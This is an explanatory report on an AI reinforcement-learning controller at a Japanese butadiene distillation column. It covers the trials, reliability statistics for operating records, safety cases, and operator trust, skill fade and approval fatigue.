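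A hard task was a sensible choice because success on an easy one would have proved little. If a simple control loop can hold a level, a plant has no reason to accept a trained model that nobody can read. But this task was also small, involving two valves on a process that people could manage with an adjustment every quarter of an hour. The plant could check the product against a specification, and the operators could take back control of the valves. Starting up a whole plant is also hard, but a failed attempt could leave it in many different states, few of which would be as easy to recover from.

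### What the controller observes, chooses and is rewarded for

The AI uses factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), a form of reinforcement learning that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher scores. The companies have not published the scoring formula for the column, but *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the use of FKDPP's parent method on equipment simple enough to follow in detail.

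A pump lifts water into the highest of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the lowest. The controller has to keep the lowest tank 30% full using only the valve that feeds the highest, so each move takes time to have an effect. Every two seconds the controller receives the three levels, two flows and the valve position. It then chooses one of five moves: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. The reward depends on the level *L* in the lowest tank:

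*R* = 0.1 × (30 − |*L* − 30|)

The controller gets 3 points when the level is exactly right, 2 when it is ten percentage points too high or too low, and none when the tank is empty. Chasing the next reward would not work, because water let in now reaches the lowest tank later. The method therefore estimates a value for each state *s*, which includes the rewards that should follow from it:

*V*(*s*) = max over moves of the average of [*R* + *γV*(*s*′)]

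Here *s*′ is the state after the move, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Opening the valve when the lowest tank is empty brings no reward at first, but it has a high value because it moves the level towards 30%.

Training took 30 trials of 200 moves each, or about four hours. That is very little for reinforcement learning, which often needs far more practice than real equipment allows. "Dynamic policy programming" keeps each update to the policy small, which limits the damage from one misleading trial. The "kernel" part estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states in the data. "Factorial" refers to an extension for plants with many valves. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have almost ten million. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*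 (2020) describes a close relative of FKDPP that splits the actions into smaller groups to avoid searching every combination.

The trained controller brought the tank to a steady level in 82 seconds, against 208 for a conventional loop. It had learned to open the valve fully and begin closing it before the water reached the target. It needed four sets of readings per move to do this, and with only one set it never settled reliably. Once settled, it was also less accurate, averaging 31.4% against a target of 30%, which the conventional loop held almost exactly. The reward has no equivalent of the term in a conventional loop that removes small errors by growing while they persist, and an error of 1.4 percentage points lowers the reward by only 0.14 out of 3.

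On the butadiene column, the AI's inputs include the outside temperature, and it sets the two valves directly instead of passing setpoints to a lower-level control loop. The reward has to balance a steady level and good product against the use of waste heat. In Yokogawa (2023), which announced the controller's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of the reward the key to the method. A Yokogawa consultant says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the software penalises moves away from the desired result.

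A penalty is weaker than a limit, though, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. ENEOS Materials therefore put rule-based limits around the model and kept the existing alarms and interlocks active.

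### The simulator and the engineering review

The project began in August 2020. JSR described its steps to the METI council a month after the closed-loop test, and the minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022), are the most detailed account of what went wrong. Because the AI learns by trial and error, JSR wanted it to make its errors away from the plant, in a simulator that engineers built from design data and checked against plant records. They then ran a month's worth of learning in a day, repeated this several times and kept the model that compared best with past data.

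The engineers next ran the model on two years of past data, then on live data from the column. With the past data, they checked whether the model was stable and how it would have responded to past problems, according to Yokogawa (2022), the joint announcement of the test. With live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If the team could not explain one of the model's actions, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they trained the model further.

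Engineers can use past data to find strange decisions by the AI, but not to see what those decisions would have led to. Suppose the AI would have cut the steam to a column at ten o'clock, but the operator did not. The readings at a quarter past ten come from a column that still had the extra steam, so the AI makes its next decision from conditions the operator kept under control, and its errors never build up. Shadow mode on live data has the same weakness. Errors can build up in a simulator, but only in the ways its builders modelled.

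That makes the source of the simulator important. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) shows that Yokogawa now offers a process that uses AI to generate the simulator from two years of plant history. This could save a lot of modelling work, but a simulator made this way is least reliable in conditions the plant has rarely or never been in, which include most emergencies.

A review can also narrow the AI's task. The parent company, ENEOS Corporation, was developing a different AI for its own butadiene unit, with about 12 variables to adjust and 25 to control. The unit already had a hazard study, a management of change review and interlocks, but the company told METI that it struggled to judge the AI's reliability because there was no earlier case to compare it with. It worked through a government guideline on AI reliability in plants and found two gaps. It had to state explicitly that the AI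 was only for steady operation, not start-up or shutdown, and it needed a way to warn users when the AI had too little training data for the current conditions.

### Operators enter the moves by hand

At Yokkaichi, the next step was advisory mode. The AI recommended valve positions, and operators typed them into the distributed control system (DCS) if they accepted them. JSR told METI in 2022 that this lasted three months, while Sakura's 2026 account gives six. The longer figure may include the earlier review on live data, but the companies have not explained the difference.

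This step revealed faults that the simulator and the past data had missed. Product quality varied, and the level at the bottom of the column swung too much. The engineers analysed the model's behaviour, revised the model and chose the version with the least variation for the closed-loop test, although in places the variation was still higher than under the operators. If the project had gone straight from the simulator to closed loop, the same swings would have occurred with nobody approving the model's moves.

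Sakura says the long review also helped operators to understand and trust the model. That is plausible, since they could watch the column respond to moves they would not have made. But advisory mode can make an AI look better than it is, because operators reject bad recommendations before anyone sees what they would have done to the plant. The team therefore has to record every rejection and the reason for it. The companies have not said how many recommendations the operators rejected.

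Advisory mode, in which operators type in the AI's moves, also only approximates closed-loop control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the AI can operate two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. Advisory mode also doesn't test the direct connection to the DCS, or what happens when that connection fails.

### 35 days in closed loop

Before the AI could send commands to the valves, the plant's technical team checked its connections to the alarm and safety systems. JSR assessed safety from the plant's side, and the project team planned how people would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Neither company has said publicly who gave the final approval.

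The engineers decided in advance that the column had to run for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, writes Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. A target set in advance is harder to lower after poor results. The shutdown also gave the test a natural end and a time when the engineers could change the model while the column was idle.

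The AI ran the plant for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. According to the companies, nobody had to take over from the AI and all the product met its specification. JSR told METI that there was still a tendency to run high, though not enough to affect quality. ENEOS Corporation had already run its own butadiene unit on AI for two days, with no manual valve moves and no alarms, although Yokogawa calls the 840-hour run a world first.

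The AI ran autonomously under the supervision of operators, who were nervous. One member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to stop it but asked for permission first. The delay probably did no harm on a slow column, but on a faster process it could be too late to help by the time the call ended. A plant can avoid this by telling operators before the test that they may stop the AI whenever they are in doubt, without having to justify it.

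The test showed that the AI could control the real column while making and correcting its own mistakes, which no earlier step could have shown. It ran for 840 hours over five weeks of one winter. It could not show how the AI would perform in summer heat or on altered equipment, and it was far too short to measure the rate of rare failures.

### Routine use and the 40% steam saving

The field test resumed after the shutdown and ran for nearly a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Over that time the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and the composition of the feed changed daily. The company told METI that the AI had been in service for more than 95% of the year, which included a pause to replace the model. At that rate, operators may still have to set the valves themselves for up to 18 days a year, so they need to stay in practice.

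Yokogawa's announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant was changed during the shutdown, but its later case study reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both statements can be true if the old version still worked after the restart and the engineers then replaced it with a better one. In that case, the 840 hours and most of the following year are evidence about different models. A plant has to repeat some of the approval steps for a new version, and should decide beforehand which ones. The production team's own safeguard is that it can go back to the current model if the next one performs worse than hoped.

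The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the announcement, the figure covers only the steam that the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam that the column uses. If half of the column's steam was used to maintain the level, for example, the saving for the column would be 20%. In the announcement, the companies gave no tonnages and did not say whether they had adjusted for weather or production rate.

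Manual control was still a fair baseline for the owner, since the plant was using it before. But beating manual control does not show that reinforcement learning was the only way to get the saving. ENEOS Corporation's AI works differently. It predicts how the plant will behave over time and searches for control moves that keep it within limits. It had been running the company's butadiene unit continuously since January 2023.

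According to Sakura, by 2026 the Yokkaichi controller had run in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without a problem caused by the model. This is much stronger evidence than the 35 days, although the plant's owner presented it at its supplier's conference. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the production team would like to reach 2%.

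### Why one column does not license the plant

The team also hopes to use the AI in the downstream polymerisation plant, where butadiene becomes rubber, but expects this to be difficult. Chemical Processing reports that at the end of 2025 the company was still only looking for opportunities to expand its use of the AI.

Some of what ENEOS Materials gained at the column would carry over to polymerisation. The company knows how to connect the AI to its DCS, its engineers know which questions to ask, and its operators have seen an unfamiliar controller do well. But it would need new evidence about the model's behaviour, because the model learned to move two valves on a simulation of that one column. Polymerisation gives off heat, so a wrong move could speed up the reaction and release still more heat. An AI controller for polymerisation would need its own simulator, reward and hazard analysis,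 and perhaps a longer period in advisory mode.

ENEOS Corporation's experience suggests that moving AI to a new unit brings new problems. After its butadiene unit, the company turned to crude oil distillation. By March 2023 the AI was nearly stable in steady operation, but the company had not yet tried it on a switch from one crude to another, which refineries must do routinely. The company named difficulty, time and cost as the obstacles to going further.

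Units also affect one another. The butadiene column saves steam by using as much waste heat from other processes as it can. If a second AI made one of those processes give off less heat, the column would lose part of its supply, and its controller would have to respond to a change that may never have occurred in its training. Even if each AI had passed every step alone, the plant would still have to test them together, as Saudi Aramco has had to do at its Fadhili gas plant, where several FKDPP controllers work together.

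## How much operating experience counts as proof

By the company's account, the AI at the ENEOS Materials column has a clean record across the 840 hours of its first closed-loop test and more than four years of routine use. A record like this puts an upper limit on how often the AI fails, but that limit is higher than most people would guess.

### From clean hours to a failure rate

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it gets through *T* hours without failing is exp(−*λT*), which shrinks as the run gets longer. To test a claimed rate, an assessor first picks a small chance *α* that luck will mislead them. The run must then last long enough that a controller with exactly the claimed rate would have only that chance of finishing it cleanly:

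exp(−*λT*) = *α*, so *T* = −ln(*α*) / *λ*

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is almost exactly 3, so the run has to last 3/*λ* hours. For 99% confidence, it has to last 4.6/*λ* hours.

The same reasoning works for a safety function that acts only when needed, with demands in place of hours. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives

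*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. If the column needs its trip once a year, collecting them would take about 3,000 years, so engineers have to create the demands artificially.

The table applies the first formula to continuous running.

| Running without a failure | Highest failure rate it rules out to, at 95% confidence |
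|---|---|
| 840 hours | 1 in 280 hours, or 31 a year |
| 4 years | 1 in 11,700 hours, or 0.75 a year |
| 34 years | 1 in 100,000 hours, or 0.09 a year |
| 342 years | 1 in 1,000,000 hours, or 0.009 a year |

The 34-year row matches the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 1 in continuous use, which is also about the lowest fault rate a plant may assume for an ordinary control system. The last row matches the strict end of SIL 1. An annex to IEC 61508 recommends this longer period, 3 million hours, in a table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). (The reproduced table gives 460,000 hours for 99% confidence, which must be a misprint, since more confidence cannot take less time.) The annex is only guidance, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls it sparse and sometimes misleading.

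*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the controller is good enough. A single failure on the record raises the required operating time from 34 years to 54.

The layer-of-protection example for the distillation column assumed that a new AI might cause one control fault a year. Four years without a fault would support that assumption. The 840-hour test alone would support an assumed rate no lower than 31 faults a year, which is too high for the analysis to work. Four years slightly overstates the AI's operating time at ENEOS Materials, because Control Global reports that the period included regular shutdowns, when the AI was controlling nothing.

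### What the record has to count

The calculation depends on what counts as a failure. In the 840-hour test, the companies reported on takeovers and on product that missed its specification. Off-spec product costs money but rarely endangers anyone, and an operator may take over from an AI that was doing nothing wrong. Dangerous failures are much rarer. Nobody reported one of those either, so the limit of 1 in 280 hours applies to them too, but their rarity doesn't make the limit any tighter.

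Takeovers can mislead as a measure of safety, even though there are more of them to count. Zhao and colleagues examined this measure for self-driving cars, whose makers report how often the human driver takes control. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, or miss a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can fall while the remaining faults become harder to catch. A target for takeovers would make this worse by giving operators like those who phoned for permission at Yokkaichi another reason to hesitate.

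A takeover also hides what would have happened without it. If an operator cuts the steam and the column stays safe, it might have stayed safe anyway. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how assessors can use a simulator to reconstruct the missing outcome from readings logged before the intervention, although the result depends on the simulator. It also shows that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A plant that wants to use its record as evidence should therefore save the sensor readings, the AI's intended moves, the model version and the operator's reason for every takeover.

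Under supervised autonomy, the operating record reflects the work of both the AI and the operator. The operator may have corrected a drifting level before it became a fault, perhaps by adjusting something the AI doesn't control. Four years of good supervised operation are therefore weak evidence that the AI can operate unattended.

### When earlier hours stop counting

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without a failure for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020, the same four years as in the table, and failed the next day. On a column, the equivalent could be the hottest afternoon in a decade or a feed that the plant has never processed.

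Even a change of season reduces the value of old evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated the effect for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, and found that a thousand clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. A column could get even less credit, because hot weather reduces its cooling and nobody could start by assuming that summer is easier. The seasons and daily feed changes in the ENEOS record therefore make it more representative than the same number of hours in one winter.

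Rare upsets are harder to collect. If a column loses its cooling water once every five years on average, a four-year record has a 45% chance of containing no such event. Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a sudden change in conditions, such as an aircraft meeting violent weather, can cause a series of mistakes. A thousand calm hours therefore count as fewer than a thousand separate tests, and an assessor would learn more from the number and variety of upsets the AI has handled.

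Retraining is a bigger problem, because it changes the controller itself. Daniels and Tudor say that any software change restarts the count of operating hours, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says this is probably infeasible for learned software, because the models are so hard to explain. A plant that retrains its AI every six months never collects more than about 4,380 hours on one version, enough to support a claim of no more than one failure every two months.

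Zhao and colleagues give a new version some credit for the old version's record, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new one is no worse. In their example, a car's first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. With 99% confidence in the update, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. With 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the assessor had strong grounds to trust the first design but believes only that the second is probably no worse. ENEOS Materials would face the same question about the model that replaced the tested one in April 2022.

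Hours in advisory or shadow mode should not count toward the total either, because the operators keep the AI's errors from building up. An AI that opens a valve 0.2 percentage points too far every 15 minutes would look almost perfect in shadow mode. In closed loop, at 96 moves a day, its error could reach about 19 points in a day if nothing in the readings led it to correct itself. For this reason, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) judges a controller by sequences of actions instead of single ones. Shadow hours can still support narrower claims, for example that the program rarely crashes or loses its data connection.

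### How far testing can go

Two papers from the early 1990s explain why testing alone cannot prove software safe enough for the most critical uses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. For one experimental program, they projected that 17 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last would take 42 years even if tests ran a thousand times faster than real use.

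One way to reduce errors is to run several separately written programs and take the majority result. If three programs each make one error in a million runs, and do so independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But confirming that the errors are independent means measuring these joint failures, which are so rare that it would take an impractical number of runs. A plant that wanted two different AI models to check each other would have the same problem.

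Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean run should lead someone to expect. For an assessor with no other knowledge, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure after *T* clean hours is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 35 days without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 35 without one. Debugging brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults get fixed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each fix may also add a new fault.

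Both papers are about failure rates far lower than a well-protected column needs. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours, and their moderate range includes the 1 in 100,000 hours in the table. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of one failure in a billion hours prompted their work. They had suggested designing the surroundings so that software never has to be that reliable, for example with separate safety mechanisms. A safety instrumented system (SIS) and a relief valve do this for the column.

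### Adding up many plants

Waiting 34 years for one column to accumulate enough operating experience is impractical, but 34 columns could do it in a year. Their operating time can be added together if they run the same software under similar conditions. Learned controllers often don't meet this requirement, because each may have its own model, trained on a simulation of its own plant. The plants then share a training method and perhaps some surrounding software, so their combined record is mainly evidence about those.

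An average can also hide one bad controller. Suppose 33 of 34 controllers never fail and the other fails once a year on average. There is a 37% chance that the fleet has no failures in a given year. The pooled record would then support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, while the owner of the bad controller faces a rate more than ten times higher. The length of each run matters too. Daniels and Tudor note that a million copies running for one hour each give no assurance that any copy will run for two.

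Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Even if every project were an equally good test of the vendor's method, *n* successes out of *n* would give the next project only an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. A vendor with ten successful installations out of ten would still have a one in 12 chance of failing at the eleventh. Better rules for field data may be coming, since the draft third edition of IEC 61508-6 has a new annex on estimating failure rates from field feedback, including the assumptions behind the data collection.

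### Starting with some confidence

Assessors usually start with some knowledge from the design, the simulator results and the engineering review. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without claiming more than they can defend. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal *ε*. The method then assumes the worst case that fits this belief, in which the failure rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*, the limit the assessor wants to rule out.

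Each clean hour makes the better rate more likely, and after *T* hours the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of exp[(*p* − *ε*)*T*]. To reach a final confidence *c*, the run has to last

*T* = ln[ (*c* / (1 − *c*)) × ((1 − *θ*) / *θ*) ] / (*p* − *ε*)

If *p* is 1 in 100,000 hours, the design goal is ten times better and the final confidence required is 95%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident in the design goal needs about 9.5 clean years. One who starts at 50% needs 37 years, and one who starts at 10% needs 65, almost twice the 34 years given by the simple formula. The paper's driving example shows the same pattern. Showing that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method, but 69 million with a strong initial belief and 476 million with a weak one.

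This is a real saving, but the assessor must already have most of the confidence beforehand. With the same design goal, four years of clean running raise an assessor's confidence from 93% to 95%. No amount of clean running can support a claim to a rate better than the design goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the column, those would be the output limits and the trip, and the resulting claim would be about the protected column, not the AI alone.

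A plant manager could also approve an AI only until the next maintenance shutdown and then decide again. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach in aviation, where regulators certifying an airliner cannot have evidence for its whole service life. They need enough confidence for the first months with a few aircraft, and that experience then supports the next period with a larger fleet. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 35 days without a failure give only a 16% chance of six more months without one, while four years give 89%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out worst-case versions of such predictions for assessors with partial knowledge.

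### Simulated upsets and proofs

A simulator can reproduce in an afternoon upsets that happen in a plant only once every few years. If an AI handles 3,000 varied simulated losses of cooling without a failure, it probably fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such events. If the real column loses cooling every five years, the AI would fail less than once in 5,000 years on average, provided the simulator matches the column closely enough.

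*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to decide whether a trained controller should go into service. The method searches for the border between conditions the controller can handle and conditions where it fails, then compares the controller with about 500 others whose failure rates are known from separate simulations. It can approve the controller, reject it or abstain, in which case the plant stays under conventional control. On a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. When real conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30%, wrong approvals rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration.

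"Safe" is a modest standard here, since an approved controller may fail in up to 5% of the scenarios. In the paper mill, the limits are on the paper's weight and moisture, so a failure is more like an off-spec batch than an accident. The method looks useful for rejecting bad controllers before a closed-loop test. It cannot establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 hours, and Jang and colleagues recommend combining it with shadow mode and checks on the simulator.

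Mathematical proof could in principle cover cases that nobody tests. That would suit process plants. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that plants need their limits to hold at every moment, whereas standard methods for constrained learning mostly keep to them on average. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a description of the system rather than the system itself.

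Imrie and colleagues show that checks on a simplified model can miss poor performance in difficult conditions. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A model checker, which calculates such figures from a simplified model, found that the vehicle met both requirements, with 60.4% and 17.5 steps. It also passed ordinary random trials. But these overall averages hid worse results from difficult starts. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, the vehicle reached its goal only 57.6% of the time and spent 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. On a column, proof is more promising for the simple parts around the AI, such as the output bounds and the watchdog, than for the AI itself.

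### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Imrie and colleagues adapted an existing safety-case method for machine learning to cover controllers that learn by trial and error. Their version has six stages, from the safety requirements to tests of the integrated system, and the team returns to an earlier stage if one fails. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the controller. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents another framework of this kind and applies it to three drone applications. Neither study has shown that an assessor would accept the result for a chemical plant.

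Littlewood and Strigini warn that combining several kinds of evidence, especially informally, adds less confidence than people hope. It helps to match each kind to a claim it can support. The case for the column might look like this.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works whatever the AI does | Regular tests of the SIS, no access for the AI | A shared sensor or a new network link |
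| The AI cannot send a setpoint outside its bounds | Proof or full test of the limiter | A change to the limiter or its settings |
| The AI copes with known upsets | Thousands of simulated upsets, checked against plant records | New equipment that the simulator lacks |
| The AI causes no more than one control fault a year | Three years in closed loop without a fault | Retraining, a new feed, or removal of the operator |

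The last claim is modest enough for one column to support, provided the engineers do not change the model for three years. Until then, the plant has to assume a higher fault rate or justify the lower one in another way, and it needs an operator who is ready to step in.

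## What operators and managers require before giving up sign-off

People may not use an AI sensibly even if it has a clean operating record. An operator may switch off a controller that has run well for years, or leave a faulty one running because it has never caused trouble before. Before a plant gives up human sign-off, its managers need some assurance that operators will do neither.

### Trust that matches reliability

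*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or an automated system will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust automation too much rely on it beyond its abilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

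Operators need to learn where the AI is weak as well as how good it is overall. Suppose the AI on the distillation column is excellent in steady running and poor after a change of feed. An operator who trusts it moderately all the time, even if that is the right average level, will interfere unnecessarily in steady running and hold back after a feed change, when the AI needs correcting. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences.

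Engineers often say they trust a system when they mean that it performs well, which Bye (2026) would call trustworthiness. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye, who works for the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, points out that users can distrust a system that is always right and trust one that gives wrong answers. A vendor's test results therefore don't show how operators will behave, and the plant's own records of operator takeovers are a better guide.

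### The hardest interventions with the least practice

Even an operator with well-calibrated trust has to be able to run the column when the AI can't. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Operators must then handle the rare, difficult cases without the routine work that taught them how the process behaves.

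An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for months may perform like a novice, and will probably have to take over just when something is wrong with the plant. The expert also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

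Watching the screens is a poor substitute. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault, as the pressure loop did on the column's hot afternoon. Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system also monitor for unusual movements.

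Bainbridge suggests preserving operators' skills with a short period of manual control in every shift, or with simulator practice where that is impractical. She also recommends training in general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful automation may need the most operator training, which is a problem for an owner who hoped to save on staff. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operators at Yokkaichi had adjusted the two valves by hand before the AI took over, but their successors will get much less practice.

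### Experiments on takeover and advice

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested how people respond when automatic control fails on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 participants, mainly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups and analysed data from 87 of the participants. The first group had ordinary alarms and the second had prioritised alarms. The third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI that detected the fault early and gave its likely consequences and the steps to recover.

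The AI helped in two scenarios with faults in a tank's nitrogen supply. Participants who had it reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third scenario, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI made no significant difference to errors or to the outcome in that scenario, while prioritised alarms reduced errors compared with ordinary ones. The alarm result is tentative, because it is one of 31 comparisons between the two groups and a few would look significant by chance. Still, a plant that wants its operators to handle serious faults better might do well to prioritise its alarms before it buys an AI adviser.

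The nitrogen faults began one minute into the test, when participants were still fresh, so the experiment provides little evidence about how someone would respond after watching an AI run smoothly for six hours or six months. Bye still lists it as an open question whether people can intervene after a long period of monitoring alone.

Explanations, a common remedy for poor trust, can raise trust without improving judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment, not set in a control room, with an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of input and an explanation in words.

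| | Overall advice only | Detailed advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller version made people more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. For every 100 recommendations, they accepted about seven more good ones and two more bad ones. That is a net gain if the harm from a bad recommendation is less than about 3.4 times the benefit of a good one. It could easily be a net loss on a column, where a good recommendation may save a little steam and a bad one may trip the plant.

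When a plant trials an AI that explains its advice, faster decisions and more trust are good results only if the advice is right. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, reports that explanations led to both and treats both as benefits. However, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites earlier studies that link more elaborate explanations, and harder tasks, to stronger overreliance. A plant can check for overreliance by including wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and counting how many the operators catch with and without the explanation.

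### When approval becomes a formality

The ENEOS advisory period is a good argument for keeping sign-off, since it exposed faults that the simulator had missed. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also offers some support for sign-off. It compared several arrangements in a simulated steam-generator task, and operation by consent and high automation had the best combined effectiveness.

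Approval only helps, though, if the person giving it is paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents ask for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of these systems also erodes the skills needed to oversee them. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software development, but control rooms have a similar problem.

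If an AI recommends a move every 15 minutes and one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, the column gets a dangerous recommendation about every ten days. With four crews sharing the work equally, each sees one about every six weeks, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. An AI that sends a new setpoint every minute would need 720 approvals in a 12-hour shift, too many for anyone to consider properly.

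Sign-off is most useful while the AI is new and makes frequent mistakes. By the time the AI is good enough for the owner to consider removing sign-off, the approvals have probably lost much of their value, which weakens the argument for keeping them on routine moves. Supervised autonomy is still risky, because an operator who only watches has even less to keep them alert than one who approves each move. A sensible compromise is to let the AI make routine moves within its operating envelope and have people approve rarer decisions, such as widening the envelope, installing a new model version or restarting after a trip.

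Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of the people on watch and training to recognise fatigue. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, which is to give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to think. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Bad advice is better kept to the simulator, where it can test operators without putting the plant at risk.

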